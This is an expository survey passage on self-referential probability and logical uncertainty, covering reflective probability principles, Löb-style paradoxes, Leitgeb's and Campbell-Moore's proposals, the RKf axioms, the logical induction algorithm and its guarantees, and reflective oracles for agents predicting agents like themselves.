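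The principle also allows more than one function. Let H be a sentence equivalent to P⌜H⌝ > ½. An agent can consistently give H probability 1, and it is then certain that H's probability is above ½, as the principle requires. It could instead give H probability 0 and still be consistent. Löb's theorem shows that Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, is provable, but no comparable result settles H. Two agents that each cooperate when they consider the other's cooperation more likely than not could therefore both defect. Guaranteeing cooperation takes another argument, based on Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem.

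### Certainty and truth

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no consistent language of this kind can define its own truth. Logicians usually respond to that theorem either by discussing a language's truth in a separate, stronger language, or by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false. The draft's objection to the second response is that nothing limits how many sentences lack a truth value, and the language has no test for which ones do. With the reflection principle, every sentence has a probability, the logic remains classical, and the language can describe its own probabilities as precisely as one likes.

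Tarski's theorem still holds, however, and probability 1 is not a substitute for truth. Let U be a sentence equivalent to P⌜U⌝ < 1. If P(U) were below 1, the agent would be certain that P⌜U⌝ < 1, and so certain of U. Therefore P(U) = 1. But then U is false, so the agent is wrongly certain that it is not certain of U.

The agent also cannot recognise that it obeys the reflection principle. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a coherent function that satisfies the principle cannot give any positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. Call this statement R. U provides a short proof:

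1. Assume R and U inside the theory. By U, P⌜U⌝ is below 1. By R, the agent is therefore certain of "P⌜U⌝ < 1".
2. That sentence is equivalent to U, so by coherence P⌜U⌝ = 1. This contradicts U.
3. So the theory proves that R implies ¬U. By coherence, P(R) is at most P(¬U), which is 0.

The hope in the post was that an agent could give R a small positive probability and then become more confident in itself by repeatedly conditioning on R, but this result rules that out. Commenters considered allowing a small error in the agent's own version of the principle, but left open whether this would be enough.

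### Infinitely many statements at once

The agent's mistake about U is infinitely small. The agent is certain that P⌜U⌝ is below 1 but above 0.9, above 0.99 and above every other fraction below 1, and no real number meets all these conditions.

This conflicts with Gaifman's condition on universal statements and their instances. Let φ(n) be "P⌜U⌝ is at most 1 − 10⁻ⁿ". Every real number below 1 is at most 1 − 10⁻ⁿ for some n, so the agent is certain that φ(n) holds for some n. But for each n, the agent is also certain that φ(0), …, φ(n) are all false. Campbell-Moore describes the failure in this form.

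*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* states the failure in terms of complete theories. A complete theory is standard if it contains all the truths of ordinary arithmetic and describes P as some actual function into the real numbers. The post proves that every coherent function that satisfies the reflection principle gives probability 0 to any set of standard theories. The complete, correct description of the agent's situation is a standard theory, so the agent in effect rules it out, even though it is right about its own probabilities to any finite number of decimal places.

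The proof adds up probabilities over infinitely many cases. The same post shows that one can place all the probability on standard theories if probabilities only have to add up over finitely many cases. But this construction gives every sentence the same probability as before, so it does not help the agent, which would still be certain that some n satisfies φ and certain of each particular n that it does not.

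Gaifman's condition rules out uncertainty about arithmetic, which is a reason to drop it for arithmetical sentences when modelling logical uncertainty. But that reason doesn't justify being certain of a false statement about one's own probabilities.

### Trusting later agents

The same error brings back the procrastination paradox. Suppose all the agents in the endless line use the same reflective P, and each presses the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. Let W(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button".

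1. Suppose P(W(n)) is below 1 for some n. W(n + 1) implies W(n), so P(W(n + 1)) is below 1 too.
2. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to "P⌜W(n + 1)⌝ < 1". This is the condition under which agent n + 1 presses the button.
3. So P gives probability 1 to agent n + 1 pressing the button, and therefore also to W(n), which contradicts step 1.
4. So P(W(n)) = 1 for every n. Every agent is certain that a later one will press, and none does.

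According to a comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Christiano's logic is otherwise a candidate for letting agents trust successors like themselves because of how it handles self-reference. A similar error occurs in chains of theories without probabilities. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if every theory in an endless sequence extends PA and proves that the next is sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models, which contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. If a button is pressed only at a step with such a number, it is never actually pressed.

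### Leitgeb's truth scheme

Philosophers had already worked on related problems for some years. In 2008, Hannes Leitgeb considered a language with a predicate T for its own truth and proposed that P(A) = P(T⌜A⌝) for every sentence A, so that an agent is as confident in a sentence as in the claim that the sentence is true. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb call this the Probabilistic Convention T in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (2018).

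The proposal gives up the requirement that A and T⌜A⌝ always have the same truth value. Suppose L is a liar sentence, equivalent to ¬T⌜L⌝. Then P(L) = 1 − P(T⌜L⌝) = 1 − P(L), so P(L) = ½. The agent is certain that exactly one of L and T⌜L⌝ holds and gives each probability ½.

One way to obtain such probabilities is to start with a guess about which sentences are true, evaluate every sentence using that guess, and repeat with the results as the next guess. L alternates between true and false, so it is true half the time. Campbell-Moore and colleagues extend this method to sequences that continue past every finite stage. Leitgeb's scheme requires probabilities to add correctly only in finite sums, and it originally concerned sentences about truth rather than sentences such as G. He later began to extend it to self-referential probability, but according to Campbell-Moore the result violates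 Gaifman's condition as badly as the reflective P does.

### Probabilities that remain partly undetermined

Campbell-Moore drops the assumption that every sentence has a single probability. Her construction follows Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which starts with no sentences evaluated and assigns truth values in stages, evaluating a sentence after the sentences it depends on. She adds a set of possible worlds and gives each world a probability distribution over the set. "The probability of A is at least r" becomes true when the worlds where A is already true have total probability at least r, and false when the worlds where A is already false have total probability greater than 1 − r.

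Evaluating G requires knowing whether its probability is below ½, which in turn requires a value for G. G therefore stays undecided, and its probability gets only the range from 0 to 1. Other sentences get narrower ranges. If a fair coin lands heads in half the worlds, "heads or G" is true in those worlds and undecided in the rest, so its probability ranges from ½ to 1.

The drawback is that "G or not G" no longer has probability 1, since neither G nor its negation ever gets a value. But a form of introspection still holds, which Campbell-Moore states using truth: if it is true that the probability of A is at least r, the agent gives this fact probability 1. Since "the probability of G is at least ½" never becomes true, the principle implies nothing about G and the contradiction does not arise. A suitable version of Gaifman's condition also holds if the distributions over worlds satisfy it.

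MIRI's objection to undefined truth values applies here too, and a range from 0 to 1 doesn't help an agent decide what to do. The theory is also hard to use as a formal system, because to capture it completely Campbell-Moore needs a rule that infers "A(n) holds for every n" from infinitely many premises, and no program can check such a proof.

In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore also considers agents whose beliefs are a set of ordinary probability functions, which makes "G or not G" certain again. For example, the set might contain two functions, one giving G probability 0 and the other giving it 1. G is true under the first function and false under the second, so updating each function to match G's truth value changes the 0 to 1 and the 1 to 0. The set still contains the same two functions' values for G, so it is stable even though neither function is.

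### Axioms without introspection

*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) keeps single-number probabilities, classical logic and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Its basic theory, RKf, treats probability as a predicate Pr. Under the theory's Necessitation rule, if it proves A, it also proves Pr(A) = 1. The theory keeps the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true, but only for purely mathematical sentences. Together with Necessitation, the unrestricted principle would produce the knower paradox, with "has probability 1" in place of "the agent knows".

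RKf also cannot consistently include the introspection axiom that if Pr(A) = 1, then Pr(Pr(A) = 1) = 1. With this axiom, "has probability 1" would satisfy all three derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem would apply to it. RKf proves that Pr(⊥) = 0, so it also proves "if Pr(⊥) = 1, then ⊥". By Löb's theorem, the extended theory would then prove ⊥. Cieśliński and colleagues derive the contradiction directly, using the sentence U. They also show that an agent cannot have the axiom that if Pr(A) < 1, then Pr(Pr(A) < 1) = 1. The converse of the first axiom, that if Pr(Pr(A) = 1) = 1, then Pr(A) = 1, is consistent with RKf.

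Two of their results limit how far an agent can trust its own judgement or that of others. One is that no consistent theory extending RKf can prove that all its theorems have probability 1. If one could, it would prove that ⊥ has probability 1 if ⊥ is provable. Since Pr(⊥) = 0, it would then prove its own consistency. They leave open whether a theory could prove the conditional version, that A has probability 1 given that A is provable.

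The other concerns a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which says that given that one's later probability for A will be a, one's present probability for A should be a. An agent that applied this to a successor would defer to it completely. Van Fraassen regarded the special case where "later" means now as uncontroversial. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that this case is inconsistent with RKf:

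1. Given that Pr(U) = 1, U is false, so its conditional probability is 0. The principle requires 1. The two can be reconciled only if the condition has probability 0, so Pr(Pr(U) = 1) = 0.
2. "Pr(U) = 1" is equivalent to ¬U, so Pr(¬U) = 0 and Pr(U) = 1.
3. The theory has now proved Pr(U) = 1. By Necessitation it proves Pr(Pr(U) = 1) = 1, which contradicts step 1.

The version about later probabilities also fails if the agent learns nothing in the meantime and keeps the same probabilities. So an agent that accepts these axioms cannot defer completely even to an unchanged copy of itself.

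RKf has a standard model, unlike the reflective P. Adding Gaifman's condition as an axiom gives a theory that is still consistent but proves that some number has a certain property, while also proving of each ordinary number that it lacks that property. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as inconsistency and recommend RKf as the safer basis. However, RKf cannot represent uncertainty about mathematics, because it gives a mathematical sentence probability 1 exactly when the sentence is true.

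| Approach | What it gives up | Probability of a liar sentence | Gaifman's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues | Exact self-knowledge | ½ for G | Fails |
| Leitgeb (2008) | Certainty that A and "A is true" agree | ½ for L | Not required |
| Campbell-Moore | A single probability for every sentence | From 0 to 1 for G | Holds in a modified form |
| Cieśliński and colleagues | Introspection, and the truth of everything with probability 1 | Left open for G | Left out, because adding it proves falsehoods |

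The reflective P is the most useful of these for modelling an agent that has not worked out all of mathematics, because it can represent uncertainty about arithmetic while assigning every sentence a definite probability. Its weakness is in reasoning about infinite sequences, including those of successors.

### Betting on G

Suppose an agent assigns probability q to G and is willing to buy or sell, at price q, a ticket that pays 1 if G is true. Suppose also that a bookmaker knows q.

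- If q is below ½, G is true. The bookmaker buys the ticket for q and collects 1, and the agent loses 1 − q, which is more than ½.
- If q is at least ½, G is false. The bookmaker sells the ticket for q, and the agent loses q, which is at least ½.

An incoherent agent can avoid a sure loss on ordinary sentences by changing its probabilities, but no probability for G avoids one. The best the agent can do is assign G probability ½, as the reflective P does, and lose exactly ½.

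Michael Caie has used such sentences to argue that rational degrees of belief need not be coherent. In his view, an agent should evaluate degrees of belief only by considering how things would be if it adopted them. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to G and ¬G, and its error is the sum of their squared distances from the truth. If it gives ½ to each, G is false and the error is ¼ + ¼ = ½, the lowest that any coherent pair can achieve. If it gives ½ to G and 1 to ¬G, G is still false but the error is only ¼, so the incoherent pair is better by this standard.

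Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's standard can also require negative degrees of belief and different degrees of belief in logically equivalent sentences. She takes this as a reason to reject the standard and proposes that agents judge possible degrees of belief from the perspective of the ones they already have. This seems right, since under Caie's standard an agent can reduce its error by changing the facts instead of judging them better.

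The bookmaker example suggests that an agent should not bet on such sentences at prices equal to its degrees of belief. If Alice knows that her degree of belief in her promotion is exactly ½, she can work out that she won't get it and refuse to pay anything for the ticket. But her degree of belief has to stay different from that price, because if she lowered it to match, she would get the promotion and the ticket would pay 1.

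An agent with a reflective P cannot use this solution, because it does not know whether its probability for G is below ½. It will pay ½ for a worthless ticket. The bookmaker profits only by knowing which side of ½ the agent's probability is on. A logical inductor makes this hard to exploit by keeping its prices for such sentences close to ½, with fluctuations too fine for any efficient betting strategy to profit from.

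## Computing calibrated beliefs about logic

A bookmaker who has proved a theorem can profit from anyone who sells shares in it for less than 1. To be safe from every bookmaker, an agent would have to recognise every theorem from the start, which no program can do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) requires only that no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one. It gives a program that meets this requirement, and shows that any such program is calibrated, has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and has a form of trust in its later beliefs.

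### Prices, proofs and traders

A logical inductor outputs a list of prices every day. The price of the sentence A on day n, written Pₙ(A), is between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of A. A share in A pays 1 if A is true and nothing if A is false.

A separate deductive process slowly reveals theorems. For PA, it might reveal on day n every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at the published prices. Its computing time on day n is polynomial in n. Its orders may depend on all prices up to and including today's, but they must vary continuously with them, so a trader may not buy one share whenever the price is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise. For example, one trader compares the prices of A and ¬¬A and trades a number of shares equal to the difference. If A costs 0.4 and ¬¬A costs 0.5, it buys a tenth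 of a share in A, sells a tenth of a share in ¬¬A, and gains 0.01 whether or not A is true.

Most sentences are unsettled on any day, so a trader's holdings have no single value. An assignment of true or false to every sentence is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem revealed by then true. Each plausible assignment gives the trader a net worth. A trader exploits the market if these net worths, across all days and all assignments plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

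A trader can profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves A ∨ B but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares in A at 0.2 and ten in B at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once the process reveals A ∨ B, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible assignment, so the shares are worth at least 10 and the trader is at least 5 ahead.

### Exploiting a price of 0.6

Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, but the process reveals φₙ only on day 10n, and the market always prices φₙ at 0.6 on day n. A trader buys one share in φ₁ on day 1, waits for its proof on day 10, then buys a share in φ₁₀, and so on.

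| Day | Theorem just revealed | Share bought | Total spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | φ₁ | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | φ₁ | φ₁₀ | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | φ₁₀ | φ₁₀₀ | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | φ₁₀₀ | φ₁₀₀₀ | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The trader never risks more than 0.6 and gains 0.4 with each proof, so it exploits the market. It has to wait between purchases. If it bought a share every day, only about a tenth of its n shares would have proofs by day n, and its lowest plausible net worth would be about 0.1n − 0.6n = −0.5n, which falls without limit as n grows.

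A logical inductor therefore cannot keep the price at 0.6. It also cannot keep returning to 0.9, because a similar trader could buy a whole share at 0.9 or below, nothing at 0.95 or above, and a linearly decreasing fraction in between. The same argument works for any number below 1, so Pₙ(φₙ) must approach 1 as n grows.

The conclusion holds however long each proof is delayed. If the proof of φₙ arrived only on day 2ⁿ, the trader would buy less often but still infinitely many times. The price of φₙ on day n would still approach 1, even though the wait for the proof kept growing. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction. They compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

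### How to compute the prices

The algorithm builds one combined trader that would exploit the market if any efficient trader could, and then sets prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

1. List the traders. No program can recognise exactly which other programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when it exceeds its polynomial. A program that has not produced a valid order by then makes no trade that day.
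2. Cap their budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, create a version that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b in any plausible assignment.
3. Combine them. Give the version of trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and add up the weighted orders. On day n, only the first n traders take part. The weighted budgets add up to 2, so the combined trader can never lose more than 2. If one of the original traders could exploit the market, some version of it with a large enough budget could too, and a fixed fraction of its unlimited gains would go to the combined trader.
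4. Find balanced prices. For any list of prices, add to each price the number of shares that the combined trader would buy, or subtract the number it would sell. Replace results above 1 with 1 and results below 0 with 0. This adjustment is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some list of prices stays the same. At those prices, the combined trader buys only sentences that cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0, so it cannot gain in any assignment.
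5. Approximate them. The balanced prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in any assignment. Over all days, it then gains at most 1.

So the combined trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

Suppose only two versions trade in a sentence A. The first has weight ¼ and orders 0.9 − v shares when the price is v. The second has weight ⅛ and orders 0.3 − v shares, where a negative order is a sale. The combined order is ¼(0.9 − v) + ⅛(0.3 − v), which is zero when v = 0.7, so the balancing price is 0.7. At that price the first version buys 0.05 shares and the second sells 0.05. If A is true, the second version loses money. A version that has lost most of its budget can place only small orders, so traders that are often wrong gradually stop affecting the prices.

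### What the prices come to respect

Most of the theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that an efficient trader could exploit the prices if they lacked some good property.

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of A kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 0.2 each time. P∞(A) denotes the limit of A's price.

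The limits are coherent. Suppose PA refutes A ∧ B, but the limits are 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for A ∨ B. Once the refutation has appeared and the prices are close to their limits, a trader can buy A and B for about 0.7 and sell A ∨ B for about 0.8. The two shares bought are together worth the same as the share sold in every plausible assignment, so the trader gains about 0.1 every day. Since P∞ is coherent, no program can compute it, by the result of Mercier and colleagues. The algorithm computes only the daily prices.

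P∞ is 1 only for theorems and 0 only for sentences that PA refutes. Suppose PA does not refute A, but A's price falls towards 0. A trader can buy one share when the price is below ½, another when it is below ¼, another when it is below ⅛, and so on. It spends at most 1 in total but buys an unlimited number of shares, and on every day some plausible assignment makes each share worth 1. So the trader would exploit the market.

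Prices also reflect relations between sentences before anyone knows which ones are true. Suppose a program quickly writes down groups of seven sentences, and PA proves that exactly three in each group are true. On day n, the seven prices in the nth group will add up to nearly 3. The same property covers the earlier requirement on triples with exactly one true sentence.

When no efficient strategy can find a better pattern, the prices approach the overall frequency of truth. Suppose PA settles every sentence in an efficiently written sequence, and a proportion p of them are true. If the proportion is also p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule could select, even a rule that uses the market's prices, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. For example, the price of "this digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.1 for a sequence of very distant digits, if they are as hard to predict as they seem. The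 sentences in the Benford test get a price of about 0.301 under the same kind of assumption.

### When the prices are calibrated

An agent that cooperates whenever the probability of a match exceeds one third needs its probabilities to agree with how often matches occur. If it assigns a 0.5 probability of a match to each of many opponents and half of them do match, it averages 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 per game. If only a fifth of them match, it averages −0.4.

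Garrabrant and colleagues prove calibration for an efficiently written sequence of sentences, each of which PA proves or refutes. Their result applies when the price Pₙ(φₙ) lies between two fractions a and b on infinitely many days. (Days with prices close to a or b count only in part, to keep the selection continuous.) If the proportion of true sentences on these days converges, its limit lies between a and b. Otherwise, the proportion still comes arbitrarily close to some number between a and b infinitely often.

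The second case allows long periods in which the prices look badly wrong. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on whether some very distant digit of π is even. An agent that cannot predict the digits should price each sentence at 0.5. If the block of 1,000 is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences (90 per cent) are true. If the next block is false, at most 1,111 of the first 11,111 (10 per cent) are true. The proportion of true sentences can keep swinging like this forever, even though 0.5 is the right price for each one.

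Calibration is also a weak requirement by itself. A forecaster whose claims at 0.8 come true too rarely can repair its record by giving 0.8 to some statements it knows to be true. A stronger theorem rules this out. It applies to any infinite set of days that an efficient rule can select using the prices, and the rule may again give days partial weight. On the selected days, the average difference between price and truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if the average converges, it converges to 0.

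The average is certain to converge to 0 if the selected days are far enough apart that one can compute the truth of each selected sentence, in time proportional to the number of the next selected day, before the market has to price the next one. An agent that meets similar opponents one after another, and learns how each match ended before the next begins, is in this position. None of these theorems gives a guarantee to an agent that meets a single unfamiliar program, because they concern only averages over infinitely many sentences.

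### Sentences about today's prices

The prices come from a program, so PA can express statements about them. By the diagonal lemma, for any fraction p between 0 and 1 there is a sequence of sentences Gₙ such that PA proves

Gₙ ↔ Pₙ(Gₙ) < p.

Each Gₙ is equivalent to the statement that its own price on day n is below p. Take p = 0.8.

1. If the price on day n is 0.7, Gₙ is true. A trader that buys a share gains 0.3 once the process has revealed the calculation of that day's prices.
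2. If the price is 0.9, Gₙ is false. A trader that sells a share keeps the 0.9.
3. If the price stayed at least some fixed distance from 0.8 on infinitely many days, a trader could repeat one of these bets without limit. So Pₙ(Gₙ) approaches 0.8.
4. If the price were exactly 0.8 every day, every Gₙ would be false. A trader could sell one share, wait for the result, and sell again, gaining 0.8 each time. So the price has to keep moving to both sides of 0.8.

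The theorem on averages implies that the proportion of days on which Gₙ is true returns arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often. So the price is typically just below 0.8 on about four days in five and at or just above 0.8 on the rest, and no efficient trader can predict which days will fall in which group.

Suitable prices exist because the traders must react continuously. A trader that bought a whole share below 0.8 and sold one at 0.8 or above would leave no price at which its order was zero. A permitted trader might buy one share at 0.79 or below, sell one at 0.81 or above, and move steadily from buying to selling in between, so that it orders nothing at 0.8. Other traders may react within a narrower range, such as 0.799 to 0.801, which pushes the price closer to 0.8. The bookmaker who profited from the reflective agent's price for G had to know exactly which side of ½ the price was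 on. A trader can compute this for a past price, but can no longer trade at it.

The prices also become accurate on ordinary facts about themselves. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b and is not too close to either, the price on day n of the sentence "a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b" is near 1. If Pₙ(φₙ) is clearly outside the range, the price is near 0. Both the error and the margin that counts as "too close" shrink to 0 as n grows. The prices therefore satisfy an approximate version of the reflection principle, and a program can compute them, unlike the coherent function that satisfies the principle exactly.

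### Trust in later prices

Garrabrant and colleagues define an expected value for any quantity between 0 and 1 that PA can describe, which lets them express an inductor's expectations about its own later prices. On day n, the expected value is the average price of the n sentences "the quantity is above 0", "above 1/n", "above 2/n" and so on. For example, if the day 4 prices of the sentences for 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the expected value is 0.6.

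Let f(n) be a later day that one can compute efficiently by the time it arrives, such as 2ⁿ. By one theorem, Pₙ(φₙ) is close to the day-n expected value of φₙ's price on day f(n). Share prices behave similarly. If everyone expected a share that costs 0.4 today to cost 0.6 next week, traders would buy it now and drive up the price.

Another theorem is, roughly, that today's probability of φₙ, conditional on its price on day f(n) being above p, is at least p. Suppose the price of φₙ is 0.3 today, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it will later exceed 0.9. The theorem requires those cases to contribute at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to today's 0.3. That leaves at most 0.12 for the other 80 per cent of cases, so the probability of φₙ in them can average at most 0.12/0.8 = 0.15.

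This trust allows self-referential exceptions because the theorem gives only partial weight to later prices slightly above p. Let φₙ be equivalent to the sentence "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is below 0.5". Given that the later price is exactly 0.5, φₙ is false, and today's prices reflect this. Given only that the later price is extremely close to 0.5, today's probability of φₙ is about 0.5. This avoids the contradiction that Cieśliński and colleagues derived from complete deference to an unchanged copy of oneself.

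The probabilistic approach needed this kind of trust for an agent that has to approve a successor, but the theorem covers only later prices of the same inductor. It gives no guarantee about a successor that computes its probabilities differently, or about the actions of the agent or its successor.

### Confidence in consistency and Löb's theorem

Con(m) again denotes the consistency of PA for proofs of at most m symbols. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, Pₙ(Con(f(n))) approaches 1, assuming that PA is consistent. This follows from provability induction, because PA can prove each statement Con(f(n)) by checking the finitely many possible proofs, and a program can write the statements down quickly, since it only has to write the definition of f, not compute f(n). The probability rises long before anyone could carry out the check.

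The same argument works for stronger theories. If the standard set theory ZFC is consistent, an inductor that receives only PA's theorems comes to expect no contradiction from ZFC within any computable bound. A reasoner could get these two results just by expecting consistency until a contradiction turns up, but logical inductors also learn to recognise inconsistent theories. If a program efficiently lists theories that are all inconsistent, the day-n price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even when the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by day n.

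PA neither proves nor refutes the sentence "PA is consistent" (assuming PA is sound), so the inductor's limiting price for it, P∞("PA is consistent"), lies strictly between 0 and 1. But for each n, P∞ gives probability 1 to the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less", so P∞ violates Gaifman's condition.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A only if it proves A. The inductor's confidence in Con(f(n)) does not conflict with this for three reasons. First, each Con(f(n)) is a theorem of PA, so the inductor is only predicting what PA will prove. Second, a high market price is not a proof and does not lead the deductive process to add the sentence to its theorems. Third, "has a price of at least 0.99" does not satisfy the derivability conditions that Löb's proof needs. If A and A → B each have probability 0.99, coherence guarantees only that B has probability at least 0.98,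 and after fifty such steps the guarantee falls to about one half.

The obstacle would return if the inductor assumed that every sentence whose price approaches 1 is true. A sentence's price approaches 1 exactly when PA proves the sentence, so this would amount to assuming that PA is sound. The theorems about trust in later prices don't require an assumption that strong.

If the successor that controls a water tank has proved in PA that the tank never overflows, an overflow at step t would yield a contradiction in PA whose length can be bounded from t. An agent that assigns high probability to PA having no contradiction up to a large enough length can therefore be confident that the tank will not overflow within the next million steps, or within any other computable number of steps once n is large enough. It can't extend the same confidence to all future steps at once, but most practical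 decisions concern a limited period. The agent gets this confidence over limited periods without starting from a stronger theory than its successor's.

### What the guarantees leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. The search for balanced prices alone makes it unusable, since with 30 sentences and prices to the nearest hundredth, there are 101³⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, lists of prices to try. Restricting the traders to those that run in, say, n² steps makes the inductor faster but leaves it unable to learn patterns that only slower traders can find.

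The criterion also does not constrain the prices on any particular day. If someone sets every price to 0 on day 23 and leaves the other days unchanged, the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one day of bad prices.

One might hope for a rule that tells an agent how long to wait before relying on a price. No computable rule can do this for all theorems. Suppose a program could take any sentence A and margin ε and return a day after which, if A is a theorem, its price always stays above 1 − ε. One could then decide whether PA proves A:

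1. Search for a proof of A. At the same time, for smaller and smaller ε, look for a day later than the one the program returned on which the price of A is 1 − ε or less.
2. If A is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof, and the second never finds such a day.
3. If A is not a theorem, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds for some small enough ε.

No program can decide whether PA proves an arbitrary sentence, so the assumed program cannot exist.

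A logical inductor also does not prioritise the sentences an agent most needs to assess. An agent facing an opponent needs a good probability for one sentence by a deadline, but the algorithm spends its time on whatever its traders trade in. In *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), Critch asks for a method of managing uncertainty on fixed hardware, such as one gigabyte of memory and a one-gigahertz processor. The method should have provable guarantees, and finding it should not require a much larger computer. Bayesian reasoning assumes unlimited computation and logical induction assumes a supply that grows every day, so neither meets these requirements.

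### Prices for actions not taken

The prices are least reliable when an agent uses them to compare actions. To evaluate an action, the agent calculates the probability of a payoff conditional on taking the action by dividing the price of "I take the action and receive the payoff" by the price of "I take the action". When the second price is close to 0, a tiny error in the first can cause a large error in the result.

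In the choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, suppose the agent thinks that taking the ten yields either 10 or nothing, and that "the agent takes the ten" costs 0.001. If "the agent takes the ten and receives 10" costs 0.0009, the conditional probability is 0.9, the ten is worth 9 on average, and the agent should take it. If that second sentence costs 0.0002 instead, the ten is worth only 2 on average, and the agent should take the five. These two prices for the second sentence differ by only 0.0007, so a trader could gain at most that much per share by correcting one to the other. If the agent takes the five, both sentences about the ten turn out false, so nobody learns what the ten would have paid.

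Early prices can be inconsistent. If the conjunction of a statement and a condition is priced at 0.12 and the condition alone at 0.01, the conditional probability would be 12, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 1. They also prove that conditioning all the prices on a fixed sentence A gives a logical inductor for the theory PA plus A. This is useful if PA does not settle A. But if a calculation shows that the agent takes the five, PA plus "the agent takes the ten" is inconsistent, and the theorems about good prices do not apply because they assume a consistent theory. The agent in Troll Bridge has the same difficulty with crossing. Random exploration keeps the probability of each action above 0, but the agent must then sometimes take an action it expects to be worse.

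In his list of open problems, Critch approaches the difficulty by asking which quantities an agent controls. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a program searches all texts up to length k for a proof that the agent takes only one box, and puts a million dollars in that box if it finds one. An agent that treats the search result as fixed takes both boxes and gets 1,000 dollars, while an agent that treats it as under its control takes one box and gets the million, if k is large enough. Critch expects control to be a matter of degree but proposes no way to measure it. A logical inductor could supply probabilities for such a measure once someone defines it.

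### Later work

Recent work mostly applies or adapts logical induction instead of making the algorithm faster. Levine proposes using it in open-source games, where the agent would assign a probability to the sentence "the opponent cooperates" while it waits for a proof. The Lean 4 proofs by Duclaux and colleagues do not cover logical induction, and its theorems seem to have no machine-checked proofs yet.

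Other authors study predictors whose environments contain other predictors. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites logical induction alongside older results on calibrated forecasting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) introduces "reflective universal inductors", which can consult an oracle about what they themselves would compute. The predictor's output depends on the oracle, and the oracle's answers must agree with that output, so the existence proof relies on a fixed point in a space of oracle-predictor pairs. In logical induction, the fixed point is a list of prices that a program can approximate by search.

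## Modelling agents that predict agents of their own kind

A Bayesian agent predicts an opponent by assigning probabilities to a list of possible strategies and updating them as it watches the opponent play. Its predictions are sure to become accurate only if the list includes the strategy the opponent actually follows. When the opponent is another Bayesian agent, its strategy is usually missing, because finding the best response to a list of strategies tends to take more computation than running any strategy on the list.

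*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small exception. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, and each expects the other to cooperate until some round t, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the values of t, including "never", its best response has the same form, so each player's list contains the other's strategy. If the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list.

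Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, considers every computable process that could be producing the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The predictor itself is not computable, so two such predictors cannot consider each other as hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this problem for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent built on Solomonoff induction, which has to be larger than its environment. Giving all the predictors an oracle that determines which programs halt does not solve the problem. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the same problem arises with any oracle whose answers are fixed.

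### An oracle with random answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, close the gap with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A query consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle is reflective if it follows two rules for every query:

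- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

In all other cases it may give either answer or choose between them at random. If M always halts with output 0 or 1, the only such case is when M outputs 1 with probability exactly p.

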